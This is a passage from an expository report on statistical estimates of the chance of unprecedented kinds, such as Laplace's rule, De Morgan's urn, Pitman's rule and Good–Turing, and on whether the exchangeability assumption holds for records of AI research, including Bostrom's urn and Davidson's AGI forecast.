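# Exchangeability and its failure in estimating the chance of unprecedented AI developments

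## How do statisticians estimate the chance of something new?

In statistics, the sampling of species problem is to estimate, from a record of observations sorted into kinds, the probability that the next observation will belong to a kthat has not yet appeared. The name comes from ecology, where a naturalist who has trapped some moths wants to know how much of the local fauna is missing from the catch. The same question arises for the words in an author's vocabulary and the genes in a tissue sample. *Gaussian credible intervals in Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen* (2025) traces the problem to a 1943 paper by the statistician R. A. Fisher and two colleagues, and cites more recent uses in the biological and physical sciences.

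AI forecasters ask this kind of question when they wonder whether the next system, paper or year of research will bring something unprecedented. The statistical tools for answering it are old and need little computation, and one requires only counting. But they all assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information, and it is far from clear that AI research satisfies this assumption.

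A *draw* is one observation in the record, and a *kind* is the category it belongs to (statisticians usually write "species"). The *novelty probability* is the chance that the next draw is of a kind not yet seen.

### Laplace's rule and the missing list

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, is that an event that has happened n times in N trials will happen on the next trial with probability (n + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the trials began. Laplace also had a version for more than two outcomes, in which there are t possible kinds and kind j has appeared n_j times. The next trial then produces kind j with probability (n_j + 1)/(N + t).

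The problem is that the estimate depends heavily on t, the number of possible kinds, which has to be guessed. Take an invented record of 100 draws that fall into 20 kinds, 8 of which have appeared exactly once. If t is 20, the probabilities of the known kinds add up to 1, leaving nothing for a new one. If t is 25, the five unseen kinds get 1/125 each, or 4% together. With the same record, the probability of a new kind rises to 14% if t is 40 and 60% if t is 200 (own calculations).

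Guessing t more carefully would not solve the problem, because some outcomes may never have been considered at all. In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), the mathematician Zabell distinguished two kinds of surprise. A person may see an event that she had considered and judged to have probability zero, or one that had never occurred to her but may look plausible afterwards. His example is a traveller in new terrain who expects black crows and comes across a giant panda. Textbook Bayesian reasoning assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes in advance and revises them as evidence arrives, so an outcome missing from the list has no probability to revise.

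### De Morgan's urn

In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a remedy: adding a category, "not yet observed", and treating it as if it had been drawn once. With t kinds known at the outset, kind j then has probability (n_j + 1)/(N + t + 1), and the unseen kinds together have probability 1/(N + t + 1).

De Morgan gave no clear justification for this, and it is not obvious that the probabilities are consistent from one draw to the next. Zabell shows that they are by describing an urn that generates them. The urn starts with one black ball, which he calls the mutator, and one ball of a different colour for each known kind. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, or with one of an entirely new colour if the drawn ball was the mutator. Each draw adds a coloured ball but never another mutator, so new colours become rarer as the urn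 fills.

The mutator need not weigh the same as the other balls. Let it have weight θ, where each coloured ball has weight 1, and suppose that no kinds are known at the start. After N draws the urn holds N coloured balls and the mutator, and the novelty probability is

$$\frac{\theta}{N+\theta}.$$

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes this version, in which the urn starts with only the black ball, and credits it to Fred Hoppe. He published it in 1984 with a sampling formula from population genetics in mind.

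Oddly, the formula does not include the number of kinds seen so far. For a fixed θ, the probability of novelty is the same whether 100 draws fell into 2 kinds or 90. Most people would expect more novelty in the second case, and a second parameter allows the formula to reflect that.

Pitman (1995), in *Exchangeable and partially exchangeable random partitions*, gives the rule in its general form. Let k be the number of kinds seen so far. A kind that has appeared n_j times gets probability (n_j − α)/(N + θ), and the novelty probability is

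$$\frac{\theta+\alpha k}{N+\theta}.$$

Pitman's rule subtracts a fraction α of a draw from the count for each known kind and adds the total to the weight for unseen kinds. In the case that matters most, α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. Setting α to 0 gives De Morgan's urn. Pitman also allows negative values of α, which correspond to a finite list of kinds, and with α = −1 and θ = t the formula for a known kind becomes Laplace's (own derivation). The three rules therefore belong to one family and differ in how much probability they assign to kinds that nobody has listed.

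### Counting the kinds seen once

A different approach does without θ and α. It goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking work at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where I. J. Good was his statistical assistant. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published the result and credited Turing with its central formula. Count the kinds that have appeared exactly once, call the number n₁, and divide by the number of draws. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the novelty probability:

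$$\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

Statisticians can use the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next draw shows a new kind, and a short argument with slips of paper explains why. Write N + 1 draws on slips, one draw to a slip, and shuffle them. The last slip shows a new kind only if no other slip shows the same kind. After a fair shuffle, the chance of this is the number of kinds that occur once in the pile, divided by N + 1. On average over possible piles, the chance of a new kind therefore equals the expected number of kinds seen once in N + 1 draws, divided by N + 1. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, give the same expression as Good's exact formula. A statistician who has only N draws approximates it by replacing the expected number with the number of kinds seen once in those draws.

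The shuffle is where the whole argument gets its force. It works because any of the draws could as well have come last.

Good also recommended smoothing the counts first, since raw counts can be erratic. For example, if every kind in a record has appeared at least twice, the raw estimate of the novelty probability is zero, even though a new kind could still appear. He added that the method becomes more trustworthy as n₁ grows.

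### A worked example

The table uses the invented record, with N = 100, k = 20 and n₁ = 8. For the rules with parameters, θ is initially 1, and α is 0.4, the share of the 20 kinds that appeared only once. The calculations are the report's own.

| Rule | Setting | Counts it uses | Novelty probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (De Morgan) | θ = 1 | N | 1/101 ≈ 1.0% |
| One-parameter, θ fitted to the record | θ = 7.2 | N, and k through θ | 7.2/107.2 ≈ 6.7% |
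| Two-parameter | θ = 1, α = 0.4 | N and k | 9/101 ≈ 8.9% |
| Good–Turing | none | N and n₁ | 8/100 = 8.0% |

The first row differs so much from the others mostly because θ = 1 is a poor choice for this record. An urn with θ = 1 produces on average only about five kinds in 100 draws, and this record has 20. The average rises to 20 when θ is about 7.2, and with that value the one-parameter rule comes much closer to the others.

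If only 2 of the 20 kinds in the 100 draws had appeared once, the Good–Turing estimate would fall to 2%. The one-parameter estimate would stay the same. The two-parameter estimate would change only if α were refitted, and at α = 0.1 it would be 3.0% (own calculations). How a record divides into common and rare kinds is evidence about the chance of something new, and a rule that uses only the total numbers of draws and kinds omits that evidence.

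Turing seems to have been the first to notice that such patterns carry information, and Zabell illustrates the point with a die. Suppose we know that one face is favoured and the other five are equally likely, but not which face is the favoured one. In 100 throws the first face comes up 20 times and every other face 16 times, so we take the first face to be the favoured one and put its probability at about 0.2. In a different run of 100 throws the first face again comes up 20 times, but the second comes up 40 times. We now take the second face to be the favoured one, and the best guess for the first drops to 0.12, even though its own count is the same, because the other counts have changed. In studies of species and vocabulary the frequencies of the kinds are very unequal, which is why, according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), the counts of rare kinds become informative there.

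An estimate of 8% is hard to tell apart from one of 6% or 10%. By Good's approximations, the variance of n₁ is no larger than its expected value. If that value is near 8, the standard deviation is at most about 2.8 kinds, or 2.8 percentage points on a record of 100 draws (own calculation).

The closeness of the last two rows of the table is also no check on the assumption the two methods share. Favaro and colleagues showed that in a large sample from the two-parameter model, the number of kinds seen once approaches α times the number of kinds seen, so the two estimates approach the same quantity. *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model* (Cerquetti, 2019) shows that under that model the Bayesian estimate matches Good's exact formula at every sample size.

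In 1956, Good and his colleague G. H. Toulmin extended the estimate to the novelty probability after m further, unobserved draws. Their formula adds and subtracts terms with rising powers of m/N. When m is larger than N, these terms can grow very large, and Favaro and colleagues note that the formula may then return inadmissible values. A record of 100 draws therefore supports this kind of forecast to about the 200th draw and not much beyond. The two-parameter model has a formula that remains stable, but the stability comes from the model rather than from additional data. For the original record, with θ = 1 and α = 0.4, this formula gives an expected novelty probability of 5.9% after 100 further draws (own calculation).

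### Exchangeability

The reasoning about the shuffled slips relied on the draws being *exchangeable*. A sequence of draws is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. For three tosses of a coin, this means that heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all have the same probability, whether that probability is high or low.

De Morgan's urn satisfies the condition even though its contents change with every draw. Take θ = 1 and label the kinds A, B and so on as they appear. The first draw is always new, so it is A. The pattern A, A, B then requires an old kind (probability 1/2) followed by a new one (1/3), so its probability is 1/6. The pattern A, B, A requires a new kind (1/2) followed by a repeat of the first (1/3), which also gives 1/6, as does A, B, B (own calculation). Each pattern contains one kind twice and another once, and the order does not affect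 the probability.

Exchangeable draws need not be independent. If they were independent with known probabilities, the record of past draws would not help predict the next one. In the urn, each draw changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability rules out changes that depend on when something happened. Tosses are not exchangeable, for example, to someone who suspects that a cheat will swap a heads-biased coin for a tails-biased one after the second toss, because he will think heads-heads-tails-tails more likely than tails-tails-heads-heads.

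The Italian mathematician de Finetti, who built his account of probability on exchangeability, saw it as a judgement about information. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain this with an urn of white and coloured balls. The urn's composition is fixed, not picked at random, but the person drawing does not know it. She calls the draws exchangeable because she would learn nothing about the urn's contents from their order.

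This matters for how one would argue about AI. A forecaster who treats AI developments as exchangeable does not have to believe that laboratories pull ideas out of an urn. She does have to believe that, once she knows how often each kind of development has occurred, the dates would add nothing to her forecast. If the dates would change her estimate, she does not hold the draws exchangeable, whatever formula she may be using. (There are weaker symmetries, which permit some reorderings and forbid others.)

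### What the theorems of de Finetti and Kingman permit

De Finetti proved that exchangeability has a remarkable consequence. An infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent, identically distributed draws. Suppose there are t kinds, and that a sequence of N draws contains n₁ of the first, n₂ of the second and so on (here the subscripts number the kinds). Then the probability of the sequence is

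$$\int p_1^{n_1}p_2^{n_2}\cdots p_t^{n_t}\,d\mu(p_1,\dots,p_t).$$

The product inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the kinds have fixed frequencies p₁ to p_t. μ is a distribution over those frequencies that expresses the forecaster's uncertainty about them. A forecaster who judges only that order does not matter may therefore proceed exactly as if the frequencies were fixed in advance and every observation were drawn from them. The observed proportions will converge, and the forecaster can learn the frequencies by counting. Laplace's rule is the special case in which μ is uniform over all sets of frequencies.

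The theorem requires an infinite sequence and can fail for a finite one. If a bag holds one white ball and one black ball and we draw both, the two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws reproduces them, because independent draws with an unknown frequency would sometimes give the same color twice. The theorem applies to a finite record if we can imagine the record continuing indefinitely and remaining exchangeable. A forecaster who relies on it is therefore making an assumption about the future as well as the past.

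However, this form of de Finetti's theorem requires the list of kinds, so it does not cover the panda. In the 1970s, while working on genetics, the English mathematician J. F. C. Kingman found a counterpart that does. Zabell argues that Kingman's result is the right foundation for predicting unanticipated kinds.

Statisticians can ignore the names of the kinds and record only which draws match. In the sequence A, B, A, C, B, draws 1 and 3 match, draws 2 and 5 match, and draw 4 stands alone. This is a partition, a division of the numbers 1 to 5 into groups. A forecaster who doesn't know which kinds exist can still judge how likely such groupings are. A random partition is exchangeable if its probability depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which draws are in them.

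Kingman's theorem states that every exchangeable random partition of an endless sequence is a mixture of paintbox processes. A paintbox process is like throwing darts at random at a strip of unit length, painted with coloured bands of various widths. Part of the strip may instead be shaded so that no two points share a colour. Two darts in the same band represent two draws of one kind. A dart in the shaded part represents a kind that will never appear again. Anyone who considers the groupings exchangeable may therefore reason as if the strip existed and only the widths were unknown.

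Zabell infers from this that, in an endless sequence, a new kind either never recurs or recurs infinitely often. Richard Price partly anticipated this in 1764 in his appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay on chance, where he argued that the first appearance of an event shows that it is possible but gives no reason to think it happens regularly.

Kingman's theorem lets a forecaster hold and revise opinions about how common different kinds are without a list of all the possible kinds. She can ask how common the most common kind is, how common the next one is, and how much of the total probability belongs to kinds not yet observed.

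It also counters the objection that De Morgan's rule is arbitrary. Laplace's rule for t kinds credits each kind with an imaginary count of 1. If each kind instead gets a small count a, the t − k unseen kinds have total probability (t − k)a/(N + ta). As t grows without limit and a shrinks so that ta approaches a fixed number θ, this expression tends to θ/(N + θ), which is the urn's novelty probability (own derivation, along the lines of Kingman's limit). Zabell calls the corresponding distribution over band widths the canonical "ignorance prior" for such problems. That seems right about the form of the rule, but ignorance does not determine the value of θ, and in the worked example increasing θ from 1 to 7.2 raised the answer from 1.0% to 6.7%.

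The theory gives a probability that the next draw will be of some new kind, but doesn't predict which kind. A forecaster who wants to know the chance of one particular unprecedented development, or how much harm it would do, needs other information.

### Fixing the draws and the kinds

All the estimates so far depend on counting the draws and sorting them into kinds, so someone must first decide what counts as one draw and when two draws are of the same kind. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw that prediction without a list of kinds would still need a relation of the form "belongs to the same species as". Zabell reports that Carnap set the idea aside as too complicated for the field at the time.

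In ecology the relation is usually settled before the statistician starts work, but in AI it is not. One person may count each model release as a draw, and another may count each year of research. One may sort releases by the technique behind them, and another by the tasks they can do. These choices can affect the estimate more than anything else does. Suppose that in the worked example a stricter editor decides that the 8 kinds seen once are variants of 2 broader kinds, with 4 draws each. The draws have not changed, but no kind now appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls from 8% to zero (own calculation).

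No way of sorting developments into kinds is neutral, and the forecaster has to choose one that suits the question. From here on, this report takes the kinds as given. The remaining difficulty is the order of the draws, which would be a problem even if everyone agreed on how to sort them.

The order of developments seems to matter in the history of AI. Researchers build new systems out of older ones, so a shuffled record in which chatbots came before the neural networks they run on is close to impossible. Under exchangeability, that record would be exactly as probable as the real one. The pace of development has also quickened, and once-dominant methods have given way to others, so how often developments occurred in one decade may be a poor guide to the next.

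## What does exchangeability rule out in a record of discoveries?

A shuffled history of AI looks absurd, but a forecaster cannot tell from that impression which features of the real history conflict with exchangeability, or how badly. To find out, she needs to derive consequences of exchangeability and compare them with dated records. The easiest consequence to derive concerns the rate at which new kinds appear.

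### Novelty per draw cannot be expected to rise

Suppose that before seeing any draws, a forecaster writes down the probability that draw 2 will show a new kind, then the probability for draw 3, and so on. If she considers the draws exchangeable, these probabilities can never increase from one draw to the next.

The proof is short. Draw n + 1 is new if it differs from all n draws before it. Exchangeability lets us swap draw 1 with draw n + 1 without changing any probability, and after the swap the condition is that draw 1 differs from draws 2 to n + 1. Hence

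$$P(\text{draw } n+1 \text{ is new}) = P(\text{draw } 1 \text{ has no match among draws } 2,\dots,n+1).$$

Each extra draw might match draw 1, so the right-hand side either falls or stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on an infinite sequence or on the theorems of de Finetti and Kingman, and it holds however common or rare the kinds are.

A graph of the expected number of kinds against the number of draws can therefore be straight or bend downwards, but not upwards. In De Morgan's urn with θ = 7.2, for example, the first 100 draws produce about 20 kinds on average and the next 100 only about 5 more (own calculation). This limit applies to new kinds per draw, so a rising number of discoveries per year may only mean more draws per year.

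A record in which new kinds arrive faster and faster does not necessarily refute exchangeability. The probabilities on the forecaster's list are averages over all the histories that might follow, and her estimate can rise in a single history. Under the two-parameter rule with α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the novelty probability after 20 draws and 8 kinds is 5/21, or 23.8%. It rises to 5.5/22, or 25.0%, if the next draw shows a new kind, and falls to 5/22, or 22.7%, if it shows an old one. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 23.3%, slightly below the starting point, as the proof requires (own calculation).

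The rise can also be much larger. A forecaster might think it equally likely that the balls in a large urn are all the same colour and that they are all different colours. After the first draw, her probability of seeing a new colour next is 1/2. If the second ball has a new colour, she knows that all the balls differ in colour, and that probability rises to 1, even though her draws are exchangeable.

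In both examples the estimate rises because the forecaster is still learning how common the kinds are. If she knew the widths of the bands on Kingman's strip, her novelty probability could never rise, since each new band a dart hits leaves less of the strip unseen (own derivation). Learning can easily explain a rise after a few early surprises, but a rise that continues for hundreds of draws is much harder to explain this way. Such a rise is evidence against exchangeability, although exchangeability does not rule it out.

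### Methods that fade

As we saw, a new kind in an endless exchangeable sequence either never appears again or recurs for ever. Zabell adds that a kind that appears twice will recur for ever, because the second appearance shows that it has a positive probability of recurring. If AI papers were exchangeable draws, a method that had appeared in two of them would therefore keep appearing for ever, and its share of papers would stabilise in the long run.

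A version of this also holds for real records, which are finite. If a kind appears 10 times in an exchangeable record of 100 draws, the chance that all 10 fall in the first half is about 1 in 1,700 (own calculation). Under exchangeability, then, methods that appear often for a while and then disappear should be very rare.

Recurrent networks, neural networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, are a good case to check. They dominated language processing until the Transformer, a 2017 design that relates all the words of a passage to each other directly. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) collected 39,116 computational-linguistics preprints from 2013 to 2022, 23,567 of them about modelling sequences. They used a language model to identify the type of architecture from titles and abstracts. The share of recurrent models peaked at 43%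 in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while the Transformer's share rose from zero to 47%.

In a sample of about 100 abstracts, the language models' labels for whether a paper relied on recurrence matched the final human labels 74% of the time, or 88% when off-topic papers were left out. Errors of this size would not make a steady share look like a fall from 43% to 7%. Word counts from *D3* (2022), a dataset of computer-science papers, point to the same decline without relying on machine judgement. *D3* lists "lstm" (the name of the best-known recurrent network) and "recurrent" among the terms that became less common in language-processing papers, while 90 papers mentioned "bert", a Transformer model, in their abstracts in 2021.

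If papers were exchangeable, they would behave like independent draws with a fixed share of recurrent models, by de Finetti's theorem. Chance does not explain a fall of 36 percentage points under that assumption. Even with only 100 papers in each of the two years, the fall would be about six standard errors (own calculation), and the sequence-modelling set averages about 2,400 papers a year.

*A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2022) describes exchangeability as two requirements combined. One is stationarity, which means that shifting the whole window of observation forward in time leaves the probabilities unchanged. The other is that, given the past, every future draw has the same distribution. A forecaster at the end of 2016 who accepted the second requirement would have had to give a paper from 2022 the same chance of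 using a recurrent network as a paper from 2017. The actual shares of papers using one differed so much between those years that her forecast would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

Other approaches have risen and then declined, as recurrent networks did. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) traces the rise of statistical machine translation in the early 2000s and its decline as neural translation took over. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) found that in 2023 BERT models made up 25% of the language models mentioned in papers at a major conference, down from a share in 2020 about as large as those of the top two families in 2023 combined. Outside language processing, *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that convolutional networks, a design widely used for images, dominated the growth of machine learning in science from 2015 to 2021 and then declined.

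None of these methods has disappeared entirely, and no finite record can show that a method will never recur. A method can also keep recurring forever while its share of papers shrinks to zero. Suppose that paper number n uses it with probability 1/n, independently of the other papers. The method never stops appearing, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. If the probability were 1/n² instead, the appearances would eventually end. The two cases would be very hard to tell apart in practice, but exchangeability excludes both, because it requires a recurring kind to keep a positive long-run share. We should therefore test exchangeability against the historical shares, which have changed far too much to fit it.

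Counting mentions may even hide some of the decline, because papers on a method's variants can keep mentioning the original after people have stopped using it. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) suggests that the LSTM's influence peaked after 2015 partly because papers on its variants also mentioned the original.

### Reading the record backwards

Under exchangeability, a record of discoveries is equally probable in any order, including in reverse. This seems to rule out exchangeability in any field where methods build on earlier ones. The gated recurrent unit is a variant of the LSTM, and BERT is built from the Transformer, so nobody could have published either one before the method it builds on.

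Exchangeability gives definite odds for such orderings. If one kind appears a times in a record and another appears b times, the former turns up first with probability a/(a + b). Two methods that each appear once are therefore equally likely to come first. If ten methods each appear once and each builds on the one before, exchangeability gives a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of finding them in the workable order (own calculation). The chain has to come from what the methods technically require, because a chain read off the dates could make any order look extremely improbable.

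BERT's dependence on the Transformer rules out exchangeability for a record that names each kind of discovery, but it does not by itself invalidate an estimate of the novelty probability. Kingman's theorem requires only the pattern of matches. Without names, a chain of ten different methods is ten draws that do not match, and reversing the chain leaves that pattern unchanged. A forecaster can therefore accept that some discoveries had to come in a fixed order and still treat the matches as exchangeable. That assumption becomes doubtful when dependence between discoveries also affects how often new kinds appear or how long old ones last.

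The pattern of matches can also fail the reversal test, as it does in a standard model of invention. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) found that US patents reuse combinations of technologies far more than a random search through the possible combinations would. It compares the uneven frequencies to those of a Yule–Simon process, in which kinds that are already common grow faster. Heavy reuse is compatible with exchangeability, since De Morgan's urn is exchangeable and also favours common kinds. But in the simplest Yule–Simon process, every draw after the first has the same probability of producing a new kind. If that probability is 0.2, the pattern A, A, B has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reversed pattern, one kind followed by two of another, has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.08 (own calculation).

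This process isn't exchangeable, even though novelty per draw never rises, because the early kinds have a head start that the later ones do not make up. A record of AI research could fail to be exchangeable in the same way, even if it showed no acceleration.

### Asking one model the same question

In some sampling problems, exchangeability holds because the experimenter arranges it. If someone asks a language model the same question thousands of times, with the same settings and no memory between queries, each reply is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so the order of the replies doesn't matter.

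Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used this set-up to estimate how many items nine language models could produce but had not yet produced. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. Their software checked the answers against outside databases and merged different names for the same item. They counted how many items had appeared once, twice and so on, and applied a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin forecast, which damps the terms that make the original unstable. The table gives some of the results for theorems, under a strict rule that counts only items with "theorem" in their names.

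| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total once unseen theorems are included. The gap between the number named and the estimated total could be larger for diseases, where LLaMA-V3-70B named 1,777 and the method estimates a total of 7,564.

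To check the forecasts, Li and colleagues hid some of the answers and predicted how many new theorems they would contain. Over 100 random shuffles, the predictions closely matched the actual counts, even when the hidden part was three times as large as the visible one. The totals in the table extrapolate far beyond that range, to 100 times as many answers as the models gave.

The shuffling is fair because the replies are exchangeable, but it would not be fair for the history of AI. A random half of the papers from 2013 to 2022 would include many about Transformers, which would make it easy to "predict" them in the other half, whereas a forecaster in 2016 had no such papers to learn from.

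A model that has to list 20 theorems will rarely give the same one twice in a list, so two answers from one reply are less likely to match than two answers from different replies (own observation). This means the individual answers are not quite exchangeable, although the replies as wholes are.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that, when sampling from a fixed distribution, the Good–Turing estimate is accurate in large samples however common or rare each kind is. It also cites a sharper result by the statistician Herbert Robbins, that the mean squared error is at most about 1/n for n draws. The typical error is therefore at most about 10 percentage points for 100 draws and 1 point for 10,000 (own calculation).

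This guarantee is weak for small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) tests several estimators on a question asked of a model fifteen times, where the unseen answers have a combined probability of 0.21. With fifteen draws, Robbins's bound allows a typical error of about 0.26 (own calculation), which is larger than the probability being estimated.

Other uses fit exchangeability less well. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has missed. Their fragments come from web searches, a language model's suggestions and the output of a program that improves prompts. They list exchangeability among their assumptions but admit that the draws are not fully independent, because each source delivers its fragments in a batch. They sensibly claim to estimate only what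 their own sampling process has yet to find, not fragments that only some other process could find.

Exchangeability can fail when a model changes in response to what it has produced. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a loop in which an AI system generates candidate discoveries, a verifier filters them, and developers retrain the system on those that pass. The candidates within one batch are independent draws from the same distribution, but the next batch comes from a different distribution, which depends on what the verifier accepted.

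For this reason Avestimehr and colleagues call the Good–Turing estimate a "local batch-diversity diagnostic". It estimates the chance that another candidate from the current model would be new to the batch, not the chance that it would be a valid discovery new to the whole archive. If a batch contains 100 different theorems that the system had already found in earlier rounds, the Good–Turing estimate is 100%, while the chance of a real discovery may be close to zero (own example). Human research is more like this loop than like 30,000 identical queries, because researchers read what others have found before they try something new.

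### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. The balls are possible ideas, discoveries and inventions. Most of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Drawn balls cannot be put back, since nobody can un-invent a technology.

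Bostrom's urn resembles those of probability theory, but he never says that it is well mixed, and his hypothesis doesn't require it to be. If it were well mixed, the draws would be exchangeable even though no ball is put back, because every order of the colours would be equally probable, as with the bag that held one white and one black ball. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilization greatly strengthens its policing or global governance. This is a claim about what the urn contains. If people keep drawing until the urn is empty, they will draw the black ball whatever the order.

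Parts of his argument even require that the urn not be well mixed, so that some draws make others more likely. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered an easy way to make nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because as science advanced, any inventive student could have come up with the same idea.

Bostrom also discusses differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. As FBK Magazine notes in its account of the argument, the order of the draws might then matter. Exchangeability means that all orders are equally probable, even if some are much more dangerous than others. It fails if the policy works, because if governments succeed in getting vaccines developed before new pathogens, that order is more probable than its reverse.

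Bostrom writes that humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck. Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next ball is black at 1/(N + 2) after N balls of other colours, but Bostrom does not make this calculation. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He acknowledges in a note that the urn metaphor has important limitations.

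The calculation would still have a problem, because a black ball that ends the civilization that draws it also ends the record. The record can then show white followed by black but not black followed by white, so the two orders cannot be equally probable (own derivation). Imagining that the draws continue after the end would restore the symmetry, but anyone still alive to count the balls drawn would find only white ones, however many black ones the urn had held.

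## Does faster AI progress break exchangeability, or only the way draws are counted?

A naturalist who sets twice as many traps will find new species of moth sooner, but the order of her catch still carries no information. Something similar may be true of AI. More people now do AI research, with far more computing power, so discoveries could come more often each year even if each draw is no different from the ones before it. If so, acceleration is not an argument against exchangeability, but it does make it a mistake to count each year as one draw.

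### Draws that double every year

Suppose that a record holds 100 draws and that its length then doubles every year. Under the one-parameter rule the novelty probability is θ/(N + θ), which is close to θ/N in a long record. Adding up these probabilities while the record grows from N draws to 2N gives an expected number of new kinds of about

$$\theta \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\theta,$$

whatever N is (own derivation). Each year has twice as many draws as the last and each draw is about half as likely to show something new, so the yearly number of new kinds stays constant.

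Under the two-parameter rule with a positive α, the expected number of kinds in a long record of N draws grows roughly in proportion to N^α. If the record doubles every year, the expected total and the expected number of new kinds per year both grow by a factor of about 2^α each year. With α = 0.5, that is an increase of about 41% a year.

The table follows both rules for four years. With the chosen settings, each produces about 20 kinds in the first 100 draws (own calculations).

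| Year | Draws in the year | New kinds, one-parameter (θ = 7.2) | New kinds, two-parameter (θ = 1, α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 400 | 4.9 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 800 | 5.0 | 26.4 |

The draws are exchangeable throughout, and the number of new kinds per 100 draws falls from 9.3 to 3.3 over the four years. Anyone who saw only the last column would wrongly think that discovery was getting easier.

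But under exchangeability, we should not expect novelty per draw to rise, or new kinds per year to grow faster than draws per year. If the number of AI papers doubled every year while the number of new methods tripled, and this went on for long, the defence that faster progress only means more draws would fail.

### What the count must not depend on

The defence also needs a count of draws that someone could have fixed without looking at the results. Model releases are a poor choice of draw because a laboratory can train many models and release only those that do something new. Every draw in its record is then a new kind, however rare novelty was among the models it trained. A forecaster can also inflate the count by treating the preview and the final version of each model as two draws of the same kind. No kind then appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero (own examples).

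The pace of the draws must also not depend on earlier results. Suppose a laboratory runs one experiment a year and adds a second only if the first succeeds, and each experiment independently has a 1/2 chance of success. A year's results can then be failure, success–success or success–failure, but never failure–success, even though the experiments themselves are exchangeable. The yearly success rate averages 37.5% instead of 50% (own calculation).

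Pooling the experiments over many years, regardless of date, brings the rate back to 50%, so this kind of dependence mostly harms conclusions about years. The dependence is more serious if the laboratory adds experiments because it has private reasons to expect a success. The pace of experiments is then evidence about future draws, and a forecaster who ignores the dates discards that evidence.

Calendar years pass both tests, since no discovery can change how many years there are. But they give a year with a handful of researchers the same weight as a year with a hundred thousand. Researcher-years and training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model) come closer to measuring effort, but both depend on results, because success attracts people and money.

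### Davidson's forecast

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, compared time, researcher-years and compute as units for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that matches people at almost all mental work and costs no more than hiring a person to do it. His report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimates the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. He takes the viewpoint of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

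Each draw, which Davidson calls a trial, either produces AGI or does not, and every draw has the same unknown chance of success, so the draws are exchangeable. Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

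Davidson replaces Laplace's rule with a family of rules that have four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first draw. The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds on to that initial estimate when failures come in. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, and the trial definition is the unit. If the first-trial probability is 1/γ and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next draw is

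$$\frac{1}{\gamma+n/v}.$$

With one virtual success, which Davidson uses for most of his results, the chance of AGI within the next m draws after n failures is m/(γ − 1 + n + m) (own derivation). Laplace's rule is the case γ = 2. With Davidson's central value of γ = 300 and 64 past failures, the chance over the next 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2%.

The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest input to estimate. To estimate it, Davidson looked at how long other scientific fields took to reach ambitious goals, how often technologies have transformed society, and how quickly mathematicians settle notable conjectures (an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year). He admits that all these arguments are fairly weak. He prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, which give forecasts between 1.5% and 9%.

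### How much the unit changes the answer

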